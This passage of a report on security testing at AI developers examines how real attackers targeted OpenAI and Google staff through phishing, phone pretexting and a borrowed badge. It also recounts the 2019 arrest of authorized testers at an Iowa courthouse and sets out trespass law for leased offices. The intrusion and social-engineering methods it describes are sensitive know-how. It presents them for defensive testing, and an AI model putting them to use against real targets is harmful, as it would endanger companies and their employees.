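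An AI developer could use the same approach by putting a worthless file, as large as a real model, on a machine with the same protections as the real one. The testers would start outside the building and continue until they removed a readable copy or someone stopped them. The company could record how far they got and how long it took.

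## Real attacks on AI developers as a check on the tests

In 2023, a Google engineer who had been stealing trade secrets got a colleague to scan his badge while he was in China. In 2024, attackers sent malicious emails to OpenAI's staff. In 2025, data thieves copied records from a Google customer database, apparently after deceiving an employee over the phone. AI developers can use these cases to check whether their testers use the methods that real attackers use.

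### A ChatGPT user asking for help

In May 2024, an outside security team warned OpenAI that a hacking group known as SweetSpecter was sending malicious emails to some of its employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), an employee who opened the attachment would have seen a document listing error messages from ChatGPT. Meanwhile, a hidden program would have let the attackers control the computer, take screenshots and copy data.

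Posing as a customer was a sensible pretext, because a company with a popular product hears from strangers all day. A customer reporting an error also has a natural reason to attach a file.

OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that its existing controls had kept the messages out of their corporate inboxes. The group had also written to employees' personal accounts, which OpenAI's filters presumably don't cover. OpenAI describes the attempts as failures but doesn't say whether the messages to those accounts arrived.

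A typical phishing test wouldn't have predicted this outcome, because companies usually let test messages past the spam filter, and here the filter stopped the messages. Testers could first send a harmless attachment with the filter on, to see whether it arrives, and then let it through to see how employees and their computers respond. The second step matters even at a company with a good filter. If a message like this reached nine people, and each had a 10 percent chance of opening the attachment (roughly the click rate for AI-personalized messages at TU Braunschweig), there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one opened it. The real chance may be lower, since opening an attached file takes more effort than clicking a link.

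Personal accounts are harder to test because a developer would need its employees' consent to send mock attacks to those accounts. It can more easily test what an infected home computer could reach. If only company-managed devices can log in to sensitive systems, as Anthropic says of its systems that hold weights, the attackers would still have to get access to a work laptop.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether its security team had noticed the blocked messages before the tip. A filter can block several emails without anyone realizing that one group sent them all and may try the telephone next. Testers could send a few related messages and see whether the security team connects them.

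The group had used ChatGPT too. Its members asked for attachment names that filters wouldn't block and for variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI concluded that the answers gave them nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. It doesn't say who was to receive the recruitment message. Posing as a recruiter would be a plausible way to approach AI researchers, who can expect real job offers from strangers. Testers could do the same, though employees might reasonably resent an employer that tested them with a fake job offer.

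### Whether Proofpoint saw the same campaign

Proofpoint, an email security company, described a very similar attack in its *Security Brief* in May 2024. The attack seemed to target fewer than ten people, all apparently with a direct connection to one leading US AI organization. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* noted that Proofpoint didn't name the organization, and that such a small, precise campaign was rare.

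Proofpoint and OpenAI almost certainly describe the same campaign. The group, month, malicious program and attachment name all match, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for a picture of the email. But neither company says outright that OpenAI was the unnamed organization, so this is an inference. A "direct connection" could also include outside advisers or academic partners, whose email OpenAI's filters wouldn't protect.

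The attackers wrote from a free email account and used a customized version of an old, widely available program. Proofpoint says almost all the addresses the group wrote to across its campaigns appeared to be public. The attackers also wrote that they were interested in being connected with "technical personnel", so an employee could have helped them just by forwarding the email to an engineer. A test that counts only clicks would miss this kind of help.

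Proofpoint thought the group was probably after non-public information about generative AI. It found signs that the operators spoke Chinese but couldn't tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. OpenAI, also relying on an outside assessment, called the group "suspected China-based". Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, reported that China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations of such attacks.

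A testing firm could imitate the emails cheaply, but the group behind them may still have substantial resources, because a well-funded attacker may try a cheap method first and save better ones for when it fails. A developer that passes such a test has therefore shown only that it can stop the group's first attempt, and it might not stop later ones.

At the 9 percent reporting rate that Lain and colleagues found, the chance that at least one of nine recipients would report the message is only 57 percent. A company that sends its test messages to thousands of people will almost always get a quick report, so it may expect to hear about a small attack like this one sooner than it would.

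### The calls behind Google's Salesforce breach

On June 4, 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* warned that criminals were phoning companies' employees, posing as IT support, and stealing data from Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer records. On August 5, Google added that "similar" activity had affected one of its own Salesforce databases in June.

In the calls the researchers studied, the caller typically persuaded an employee to approve an app that could export large numbers of records. Some attackers named the app "My Ticket Portal" to fit the IT support story. Some callers also asked for passwords and login codes. In every case the researchers observed, the attackers got in by deceiving people, without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce itself.

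Google's update doesn't describe the calls to its own staff, and the exact words and the number of employees called are not public. The caller probably pretended to be from IT support, since Google attributes the breach to similar activity. *Google warns hackers stealing Salesforce data from companies* (Murphy, 2025) reported that the hackers had links to a loose network based largely in the US, the UK and Western Europe. If so, employees might not have noticed anything unusual about the caller's English.

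The thieves took contact information and related notes about small and medium-sized businesses. Google says the data was basic and largely public, and that it cut off access after a "small window of time". It reported no loss of model weights or AI research, and the database was unrelated to both.

Google researchers publicly warned about the method on June 4, and someone at Google was deceived by it over the phone that same month. Even if the breach came before the warning, the researchers were already studying the method. Having experts on an attack evidently doesn't protect employees elsewhere in the company from it.

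The breach also bears on Google's argument that companies should stop tricking employees and rely on technical defenses. Hardware security keys don't necessarily stop these calls, because an employee who is already logged in can give an app permission to read the data. But most of the remedies that Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends are technical, such as letting only a few administrators approve new apps, limiting who can export data in bulk, and blocking or flagging large downloads. If ordinary employees can't approve the app, it matters much less whether they believe the caller.

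A good test would use the same kind of call. A tester posing as IT support would ask employees to approve a harmless app connected to invented records, and the company would record whether they agreed, whether the system let them, and how long the security team took to remove the app. The experiment at Twente in which callers persuaded staff to install a program comes close to this, unlike a test with a fake login page.

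The amount of data taken before someone intervenes is also worth measuring. In one intrusion at another company, the attacker took only about 10 percent of the data before the company noticed. In another intrusion, the attacker began with small queries and then rapidly downloaded entire tables. Testers could try both small queries and full-table downloads to see whether the alarm depends on the size of each download.

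At some other companies, the group also used stolen logins to get from Salesforce into other cloud services, including Microsoft 365. An AI developer could accept the loss of a contact list, but it would want to know whether the same phone call could also give attackers access to its research documents. SpecterOps answers this sort of question by tracing chains of permissions.

### Linwei Ding's badge

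Linwei Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to the Google building where Ding worked on December 4, 6 and 8, 2023, while Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be working from his office. Prosecutors said at the trial that the employee was one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

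According to the indictment, Google had guards across the campus, cameras at most building entrances, and escorts for guests. It also compared badge scans with network logins. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team.

The false scans could therefore have exposed Ding if he had used Google's network from China on the same days. The indictment doesn't say whether he did or whether the alarm went off. Google did detect files that he uploaded from China on December 2, and an investigator spoke to him on December 8, the day of the last scan. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

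Investigators found the false scans on about December 29, when they looked at video from the entrance. By then, Google had learned that Ding had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of his own startup. The cameras had recorded the scans three weeks earlier, but the indictment doesn't suggest that anyone noticed the deception then.

The borrowed badge hid Ding's absence but wasn't used in the main theft. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors say he first copied their contents into a note-taking app and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The stolen trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that combine thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The US Department of Justice doesn't list model weights among them.

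Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. According to Bloomberg Government, Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets. Information legally counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, but the verdict doesn't settle how many people had access. If the defense's number is right, an outsider with almost any Google employee's login might have been able to open many of the same documents. The RAND exercise in which testers start with an employee's credentials would show whether this is possible.

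In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

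Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The US government sanctioned his startup and four other Chinese companies on October 19, 2026.

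To test for the same weakness, a developer could ask one employee to stay home for a week while a colleague scans both badges each morning. The company would learn whether a guard notices the second badge, and whether its software flags an employee whose badge is scanned every day but who never uses the office network. Testers hired to get in from outside would be unlikely to try this, since it requires an employee's help and doesn't give anyone access they didn't already have.

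### How closely the usual tests match

The table compares each case with a test that would exercise the same weakness and with a common test that would probably miss it.

| Case | Weakness the attacker used or looked for | Test that would exercise it | Common test that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | employees open files from supposed customers | a few targeted emails with a harmless attachment, with the filter on and then off | a link sent to the whole company with the filter off |
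| Google's Salesforce database, 2025 | an employee can approve an outside app during a call | a false IT support call about a harmless app | a fake login page that collects passwords |
| Ding's badge, 2023 | nobody checks who is holding the badge | an employee scans an absent colleague's badge | an outsider tries to tailgate |

For Google's database, the weakness is an inference from the calls to other companies.

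Testers already pose as customers and IT staff and use other people's badges, so their methods are realistic enough. The tests fall short mostly in what the company measures. A click rate doesn't show whether an employee would forward a file to an engineer, and a successful tailgating attempt doesn't show whether anyone compares badge records with what employees do.

Ding's case also included events that ordinary tests can't reproduce. In June 2022, less than a month after his uploads began, the head of a Chinese startup emailed him about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month. Testers can find out whether an employee who wants to copy documents would succeed, but they can't predict which employees will want to.

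### Why break-ins might be missing from the record

None of these cases required a stranger to get past a guard. But the public record is too biased to justify an AI developer spending its whole testing budget on emails and phone calls.

Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to publish. OpenAI disclosed the emails in October 2024, about five months after the attack, in a report on its efforts to stop misuse of its models. Companies have little reason to hide a blocked attack, because it makes them look careful. Google's breach was more embarrassing, but the company was notifying the affected businesses, so the news would probably have come out anyway. The scans of Ding's badge became public through a criminal case. Google had referred him to law enforcement, according to a company statement in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. If Google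 had quietly dismissed him, outsiders might never have heard about the scans.

The other part comes from which attacks companies notice. An email filter can keep a copy of what it blocks, and a cloud service can log each new app, but a visitor who reads a whiteboard and leaves may appear only on video that nobody watches. Google discovered the main theft by Ding about 19 months after he uploaded his first files, even though he left digital traces.

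An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose AI developers face 20 targeted email campaigns and 20 office intrusions. They notice 90 percent of the campaigns but only 10 percent of the intrusions, and disclose one in six of the attacks they notice. On average, the public would hear about three of the email campaigns. Each intrusion would have a 1 in 60 chance of becoming public, so there would be a 71 percent chance that the public heard about none of them.

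The public record also overrepresents attackers who got caught, so a developer that based its tests only on public cases would be preparing for less careful attackers. It could add cases from its own files, such as blocked emails, odd calls to the help desk and strangers found in the corridor, although these files also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

Covert tests can help estimate how many real intruders go unnoticed, because the testers know about every attempt they made. If employees notice two of ten testers, and the company catches three real intruders in a year, the true number of intruders could be around 15. This assumes real intruders are as easy to spot as testers. If they blend in better, the number would be higher.

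## The arrest of two testers at an Iowa courthouse

A covert test can end with the testers' arrest, as happened in Adel, Iowa, on September 11, 2019. The state's courts had hired Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn to test the security of several court buildings. The two men spent about 20 hours in jail on burglary charges. They later sued the county, which agreed in January 2026 to pay them $600,000. An AI developer that tests its rented offices would be in a similar position to the state's courts, which had ordered a test of a building that somebody else owned and guarded.

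The most detailed account of the night is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, by the testers' lawyer, Martin Diaz (2026). He wrote it to persuade a judge, so it argues the testers' side, but he cites body-camera video and sworn testimony for most of the events. Court and county officials gave their accounts to a state Senate committee on October 4, 2019. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) is the official summary of that hearing.

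### Two contracts

The Iowa Judicial Branch first hired the Colorado security company Coalfire in 2015, under rules of engagement that included physical tests. Coalfire delivered its report that May. Court officials told senators that the 2015 testers had worked during business hours, stayed in areas the courts controlled and hadn't broken in anywhere. The branch had also told Coalfire that it didn't control the courthouses.

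When the branch hired Coalfire again in 2019, Coalfire drafted the new contract from the 2015 documents, and the branch's lawyers didn't review it. Officials conceded that the branch might not have repeated its warning about who controlled the courthouses.

Under the 2019 rules of engagement, the testers could choose three of five locations. Four were in Des Moines, including the Judicial Branch Building and the Polk County Courthouse, and the fifth was the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. The testers could impersonate staff and contractors, tailgate employees and enter restricted areas, KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported. They could not force doors open or interfere with alarms, but they could pick locks. According to an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews, the contract also allowed limited physical bypass. A tester would probably take "forcing" a door to mean breaking it, but the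 Dallas County sheriff later applied the word to any use of a tool.

The terms on working hours were worse because they conflicted. One called for testing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is in the Central time zone. According to court officials, the branch had to approve any test outside those hours. Another term allowed physical tests "during the day and evening." Diaz, citing an affidavit, takes that phrase to mean 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., the reverse of the first term. The police reached the Adel courthouse at 12:31 a.m., or 11:31 p.m. Mountain time, which might count as evening but was more than five hours past the 6 p.m. limit.

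The judicial branch asked Coalfire not to warn local police or security staff. That is normal for a covert test, but the security staff worked for the county, where nobody had approved the test or knew about it.

The testers carried an authorization letter signed by three employees of the court administration: Mark Headlee, its director of information technology; John Hoover, an IT manager; and Andrew Shirley, who handled security. All three could authorize tests of the court system's computers, but the letter couldn't establish whether they could also permit entry to a county building at night.

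### The entries in Des Moines

The contract set aside September 8 to 13 for the physical tests. DeMercurio and Wynn started in Des Moines, where they got into the Polk County Courthouse and the Judicial Branch Building, which houses the state Supreme Court. They left a business card in the Judicial Branch Building as proof of entry. Hoover emailed Wynn on the morning of September 10, and according to Diaz, the branch congratulated the testers on getting in undetected.

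This email is probably the best evidence of what the branch's IT staff expected, because Hoover sent it before the arrests gave anyone a reason to change their story. The testers had apparently entered that building after hours. If the IT staff had thought night entries weren't allowed, they could have told the testers that morning, and the testers might not have gone to Adel that night. Hoover was also one of the officials at the Senate hearing, where the branch said it had recently discovered the after-hours entry.

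It isn't clear whether the entry went unnoticed. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two testers write that a state trooper found them in the Judicial Branch Building, checked their authorization and let them continue. A State Patrol lieutenant told the senators that he learned of the test only several days later. Both accounts could be true if the trooper didn't report the encounter. In that case, the testers' authorization letter had already satisfied an officer who worked for the state rather than a county.

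The testers say they got into every building they tried, "often by trivial means." Polk County Sheriff Kevin Schneider didn't know about the entry there until the sheriff in Adel called him on September 11. His office investigated and noted physical damage, which the hearing summary doesn't describe. The rules of engagement banned significant damage, such as broken windows.

### The night in Adel

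At the Dallas County Courthouse, the testers found a door unlocked. They closed it, let it lock and opened it again with a piece of plastic. This showed that the latch was also weak, whereas walking straight in would have shown only that somebody had forgotten to lock the door.

They then set off the alarm. Diaz says they did so on purpose, to find out whether it worked, while the testers' own statement says only that it "finally triggered." They stayed in the building and waited for the police. These are the main events that followed, with times that Diaz took mostly from the officers' cameras:

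| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:31 a.m. | An Adel police officer reaches the north doors, and a deputy soon joins him |
| 12:38 | Another deputy walks to the south doors |
| 12:41 | The testers come down the stairs to the south doors with their hands raised, and hand over their driver's licenses and the letter |
| 12:53 | A sergeant who has telephoned Shirley tells the deputies that the testers are "good to go" |
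| 12:54 | A deputy tells the testers they can leave |
| 12:56 | Sheriff Chad Leonard arrives |
| 12:58 | Leonard says the testers are going to jail |
| 1:04 | Deputies arrest them for burglary |

The first ten minutes tested the response to a break-in. The alarm worked and the police came quickly, but officers had trouble opening the doors with their access cards. Nobody met the testers until they came downstairs. No officer seems to have been at the south doors for about seven minutes, so a thief who heard the alarm might have left that way.

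The sergeant then sensibly checked the testers' story by calling one of the people who had signed their letter. Shirley later wrote that he had told the sergeant he thought the letter "covered the situation." The call might have been better evidence if the sergeant had looked up the number himself, since a burglar with a forged letter could list an accomplice's number. Diaz points out that the state publishes a searchable list of its employees. Wynn offered to show the deputies the rules of engagement on his laptop, but they didn't look.

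KrebsOnSecurity, quoting Ars Technica, gives a less favorable account of the check, in which one person listed on the letter didn't answer and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. This account and the sergeant's call could both be true if the officers reached more than one person. But the sergeant confirmed Shirley's account under oath, and the cameras recorded him clearing the testers to leave.

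The deputies were curious about the work, and the testers stayed to tell them stories about other break-ins. Leonard arrived about two minutes after the testers could have left.

### Leonard's reasons for the arrest

Leonard told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not to the courts. Wynn replied that the state's courts had hired them and given them the address. Less than 45 seconds after reaching the steps, Leonard asked the Adel police officer to take them into custody. The officer answered that it was up to the county to arrest them, and his dashboard camera later recorded him whispering that he wasn't arresting them. Leonard's deputies made the arrest.

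A month later, Leonard repeated the ownership argument in public, telling Raccoon Valley Radio that the courthouse "belongs to the taxpayers of Dallas County" and that the state could not authorize anyone to enter it. The argument is serious because a tenant can't normally invite people to break into parts of a building that belong to somebody else, and the courthouse also held county offices unrelated to the courts.

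Leonard later added that the testers had broken their contract. They had used a tool on the door, which he considered forcing it. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, but Coalfire denied this. According to Diaz, Leonard could offer no evidence of the attempt in his deposition, and two deputies' reports on the courthouse video didn't mention it. Leonard also objected to the midnight visit because of the 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. term. He told Ars Technica that he hadn't known about the "day and evening" term.

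Leonard gave another reason in the lawsuit, testifying that he hadn't believed Shirley worked for the state. Diaz replies that Leonard's recorded remarks that night were all about who owned the building, and that he never expressed doubts about Shirley. Leonard didn't speak to Shirley himself until 1:46 a.m., about 40 minutes after the arrest. On this point the recordings are better evidence than testimony from years later. They suggest that Leonard accepted that the state had sent the testers but denied that it had the right to.

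If so, a better-documented letter wouldn't have helped the testers, because the deputies had already confirmed that theirs was genuine. The testers lacked a signature from the county.

### Bond and charges

Deputies held each man on a $5,000 bond. At about 9 a.m., a magistrate raised each bond to $50,000. She later swore that nobody had told her the Judicial Branch had hired the men to test the courthouse, and that she would have considered releasing them without bond if she had known.

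Leonard and the county attorney, Chuck Sinnard, disagree about the hearing. Leonard testified that a court administrator had convinced him before 8 a.m. that the people listed on the letter were state employees. He said he had told Sinnard this, and that the two of them had told the magistrate the men might be telling the truth. Sinnard testified that he had received no such information, had come to ask for bond and had never seen Leonard approach the bench. The magistrate's affidavit supports Sinnard's account.

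The first charges were third-degree burglary, a felony with a sentence of up to five years, and possession of burglary tools. In late October, Sinnard reduced them to trespass, a misdemeanor. He dropped the case on January 30, 2020.

Coalfire (2020) announced that its employees had been "exonerated," although no court had ruled that they were allowed to be in the courthouse. The reasons given in the announcement were more cautious: further prosecution would not serve the long-term interests of justice, and the parties should communicate clearly about future tests. Coalfire credited Leonard with trying to protect the courthouse and the testers with trying to protect the information inside it.

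### What the courts thought they had ordered

The Judicial Branch's account changed in the weeks after the arrest. At first it said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records and had not asked for forced "entry into a building." The state then released the contract, which described a physical penetration test of buildings and a plan to collect paper documents at the Adel courthouse (Hanson, 2019, *Courthouse break-ins appear part of Iowa security contract*).

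By the October hearing, officials accepted that the contract covered physical entry and lockpicking, but said they had expected something milder. In their view, testers normally follow an employee through a door, sit at an empty desk to see whether anyone challenges them, or plug a harmless imitation of a malicious device into a computer. The lockpicks were for secured areas inside, where the courts kept data.

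| Question | Testers | Court officials | County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the testers enter at night? | Yes, the branch specifically asked for covert entry after hours | Only with approval, and they knew of no request for it | No, according to Leonard |
| Could they open locked doors? | Yes, without significant damage | Yes, to reach secured areas that the courts controlled | No, Leonard considered it forcing the doors |
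| Could the branch permit entry to the courthouse? | Yes | They had told Coalfire in 2015 that they didn't control courthouses | No, the county owned it |

The accounts in the first two columns may conflict less than they appear to. Diaz says the branch approved secret entry in writing and in conversation. The IT staff could have asked the testers to come at night without telling the administrators and lawyers who later spoke for the branch. Hoover's email fits this explanation. If it is right, the testers and the senior officials each described the contract as they understood it, but only the IT staff had discussed it with the testers.

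Coalfire also had some responsibility. It wrote the contract, including the two terms on hours, and selling these tests is its business. Before sending testers out at midnight, it could have asked who owned each building and requested written approval for that specific visit.

### The outside investigation

The state Supreme Court hired a law firm, Faegre Baker Daniels, to investigate. Associated Press (2019) reported on October 10 that the firm had found ambiguous contract language, poor management and supervision of the tests by the court administration, and misunderstandings about whether testers could enter courthouses after hours. The firm found no deception or bad intent by either the administration or Coalfire. It considered the greatest problem to be that the administration and Coalfire had not thought about the effect on the counties, which provide security for their own courthouses.

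The client paid for this investigation, and the chief justice's legal counsel was the firm's contact at the branch, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch. The findings are still critical of the client. The Dallas County Attorney's Office gave the firm no information, so the investigation didn't include evidence from the officers who were there, which is a more important limit than the client's involvement.

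The firm's answer on who could authorize entry depended on the part of the building. It found that the state courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, such as courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but that it was unclear whether this authority extended to the rest of a courthouse. The testers had to pass through the outer door and the hallways to reach any courtroom, so the firm did not settle whether their route was legal.

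### The order of October 10

Chief Justice Mark Cady had already apologized to the senators and taken responsibility. On the day the findings came out, the Supreme Court changed the rules for its own tests:

- Testers may not physically break into courthouses or enter them outside business hours.
- A lawyer must review every information security contract.
- The state court administrator must personally approve contracts for penetration tests.
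- Building security staff and sheriffs must have a say in the plans.
- Contracts must state precisely what testers may and may not do.

The last four rules address what went wrong in Adel. A test can follow them and stay covert, because a sheriff can approve it without telling the deputies on duty. A sheriff who knows about the test can also keep it from becoming dangerous. Schneider told the senators that his deputies would normally respond to an alarm by going inside, assuming a crime was under way. State Senator Tony Bisignano said the Iowa tests had put officers and testers at risk.

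The ban on night entry prevents another misunderstanding, but it also rules out the kind of test that found the unlocked door in Adel. A courthouse door is supposed to be open during the day, so a tester who visits at noon can't find out whether it is locked at night. Daytime tests can still show whether staff challenge a stranger, but they can't show how long the police take to get into a dark building when their cards don't work.

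The court could have kept night tests but required the sheriff's written approval for each one, which would have dealt with both the safety problem and the dispute over ownership. A complete ban was probably easier to defend in October 2019, when senators were accusing the judicial branch of hiring people to commit crimes.

### Whether a statute followed

In their 2026 statement, De Mercurio and Wynn write that Iowa "enacted restrictions" that dramatically limit security testing, and they criticize "laws written from fear and misunderstanding." They don't name a law, but their description fits the Supreme Court's order, which applies to the court system's own contracts. The order doesn't stop private companies or other state agencies in Iowa from ordering night-time tests.

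The testers wrote about the restrictions in the present tense in January 2026, so they apparently believed the restrictions were still in force. This is only weak evidence that the order still stands, because they don't mention the order itself.

In 2020 the legislature passed a weapons law that affects who controls a shared courthouse. Under the Iowa Code's *County courthouse* (2025), the courts can enforce an order against lawfully carrying a weapon in such a building only if the order is limited to a courtroom or court office. The section doesn't cover security tests, but it weakens one of the testers' arguments about the courthouse.

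### Who controlled the courthouse

That argument rests on an order the state Supreme Court issued in 2017. The court said it had a constitutional power to supervise Iowa's district courts, which included a duty to promote safety in courthouses. It banned weapons from courtrooms, other spaces the courts controlled and the public areas of every courthouse the court system occupied. Diaz implies that if the court could ban weapons in the hallways of a county courthouse, it could also send people to test the locks there.

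The 2017 order was in force when the testers went to Adel, and the legislature hadn't yet limited it. But the power to ban guns from a courthouse hallway doesn't obviously include the power to let testers in at night. The order also described security as a joint responsibility of the courts and the counties, which makes it harder to argue that either could act alone.

Diaz found more evidence of shared control in how the courthouse was run. A judge had signed a security order for the building in 2008 and made the sheriff responsible for carrying it out. A committee of court and county staff, chaired by a judge, met to discuss security. Leonard agreed in his deposition that the county had to give the courts space and that the courts were a "rent-free tenant."

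These facts undermine Leonard's claim that the building was simply the county's, but they don't show that the courts could leave the county out. A security committee with members from both the courts and the county already existed, and the branch could have raised the test with its chair, a judge, without alerting any deputies.

### The lawsuit

The testers sued Dallas County and Leonard in state court in July 2021, alleging false arrest, malicious prosecution, abuse of process, defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The case moved from Dallas County to Polk County in May 2022 and then to federal court in May 2023, where the testers claimed that the arrest had violated their constitutional rights (Kauffman, 2023, *Lawsuit over 'authorized' courthouse burglary bounces back to state court*).

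Under federal civil rights law, an individual official generally has to pay damages only for violating a right so clearly established at the time that a reasonable official would have known about it. Judge Stephen Locher ruled in 2023 that the testers couldn't meet this standard. He was inclined to agree with them that the Judicial Branch could control access to courthouses, but he found it unclear how far the branch could do so independently of officials such as the sheriff. He described the case as combining two unusual situations, a secret midnight break-in and a dispute over who could authorize it.

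Locher ruled for the county on narrow grounds. He decided that the testers could not win on their constitutional claim because it was too uncertain whether the state had the power to order the test, and he did not settle that question. Another sheriff who arrested testers after a similar dispute could make the same defense.

He sent the remaining claims back to state court without deciding whether they had merit. There the county argued that the arrest was lawful because the court administrator had no authority to let anyone into a county-owned building. The defendants later asked for judgment without a trial, and Diaz filed his account of the facts in response.

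### What the $600,000 decided

The parties settled on January 21, 2026. The testers released their claims and agreed to dismiss the case in return for the $600,000 (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The terms are public, and the testers may talk about them.

The settlement doesn't legally establish that De Mercurio and Wynn's work was authorized, though they write that it "confirms" this. A settlement is an agreement between its signers and sets no precedent for other courts. The terms Diaz lists include no admission that the branch could authorize the entry or that Leonard was wrong to arrest the testers.

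The size of the payment suggests that the county saw a real risk of losing, though it could have lost for reasons that had little to do with who controlled the building. A jury might have decided that Leonard reasonably questioned ownership at 1 a.m. and still blamed him for what happened at the bond hearing or for what he said about the testers afterward. Two witnesses swore that, two weeks after the arrest, he told a political meeting that the men were burglars in ski masks.

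The Judicial Branch had chosen the courthouse, kept the test secret from the county and given the testers their letter, but it paid nothing under the settlement. Diaz says state law made it immune from a lawsuit. He also accuses it of distancing itself from the testers after the arrest, which made them look guiltier. He calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts.

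## Who can authorize a test at an AI office or a leased data center

The testers in Iowa carried a letter from the state's courts but none from the county that owned the building. An AI developer could make the same mistake, because it may control only part of the route between the street and its model weights. Testers need permission from whoever controls each space they enter and each computer system they touch, which may involve several companies.

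### A leased office in San Francisco

Suppose an AI developer leases two floors of an office tower in San Francisco. The landlord runs the lobby, elevators and turnstiles, and pays a guard contractor to staff the front desk. Other companies rent the remaining floors. The developer keeps its model weights in a cloud provider's data center, which may well be in another state with its own laws. The developer wants testers to start on the sidewalk and get as close to the weights as they can.

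| Party | What it controls | What the testers need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | its two floors, computers and badges | written permission from someone with authority over both the office and the computers |
| Landlord | lobby, elevators, stairs, loading dock, turnstiles | written permission to enter these areas and get past their locks |
| Guard contractor | the guards at the front desk | a manager's agreement that testers may deceive the guards, and a number to call |
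| Other tenants | their own floors, staff and badges | permission only if the test affects them |
| Cloud provider | the machines, and the staff who service them | a separate written agreement |
| Police | the response to an alarm or an emergency call | no permission, but probably advance notice |

The lease probably lets the developer's employees and guests walk through the lobby, but it is much less likely to let them pick the lock on a stairwell door. The developer should therefore ask the landlord for permission, even if the testers will only pass through on their way upstairs.

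The cloud provider may itself rent the data center, in which case its permission might not cover the fence, the loading dock or guards who work for the building's owner. A developer that builds its own data center has fewer parties to ask once the site opens, but a construction company may control the site until then.

### Trespass and burglary in California

California's main trespass law, Penal Code section 602, was amended by *Senate Bill No. 602* (LegiScan, 2023). Among other acts, it prohibits "entering and occupying" a building without the consent of "the owner, the owner's agent, or the person in lawful possession." Consent from any one of them is enough. A developer that leases its floors is normally in lawful possession of them, so it can consent to a test there without the landlord, but it can't consent to one in the lobby or on another tenant's floor.

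A short visit might not count as this offense. According to the law firm Shouse Law, prosecutors have to show that the person occupied part of the property continuously until someone removed them. But section 602 separately punishes anyone who refuses to leave property that isn't open to the public after the owner, the owner's agent or the lawful occupant asks them to. A guard working for the landlord could probably make that request. So if the landlord hasn't agreed to the test, a tester has to leave when the guard tells them to, even if the client wanted to see how the guard handles an argument.

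Even with the landlord's consent, a tester might be jailed overnight if a guard catches them picking a lock and the police don't believe their authorization letter. The consent would still give them a good defense in court.

Burglary is more serious and depends on what the person intends. *Penal Code section 459*, as published by Public.Law, defines a burglar as someone who enters a building or room "with intent to commit grand or petit larceny" (theft) "or any felony." Shouse Law explains that the crime is complete on entry, even if the person doesn't force a door or take anything, and that burglary of a commercial building can bring up to three years in jail.

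A tester who plans only to photograph an empty desk has no such intent, and neither does one who plans to carry out a laptop that the developer owns and has agreed to let them take. The legal risk comes from property and systems that belong to someone else. If testers took another tenant's laptop by mistake, they would have to convince the police that it was a mistake. If they entered intending to break into the landlord's network without permission, and doing so was a felony, a prosecutor could argue that the entry was burglary.

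In a 2017 ruling quoted by the legal research service Alexi, a California appeals court described burglary as a breach of "the occupant's possessory rights." This suggests that, at least for burglary, permission from the company occupying a room matters more than the building owner's.

Testers also carry suspicious tools. Penal Code section 466 makes it a misdemeanor to possess lockpicks and similar tools with the intent to break into a building feloniously. It also forbids making a key that fits a building's lock unless "a person having the right to open the same" has asked for it. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 486* (2025) added to the section's list devices that copy keys or extend their signals, but defined them in terms of vehicles. The section therefore doesn't name badge copiers, but it does cover any "other instrument or tool" carried with felonious intent.

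In England, simple trespass is usually a civil matter, so a tester who enters a hallway after misjudging who controls it is more likely to be sued by its owner than prosecuted. But entering as a trespasser in order to steal is burglary, and unauthorized access to computers is also a crime.

### Reading badges and recording conversations

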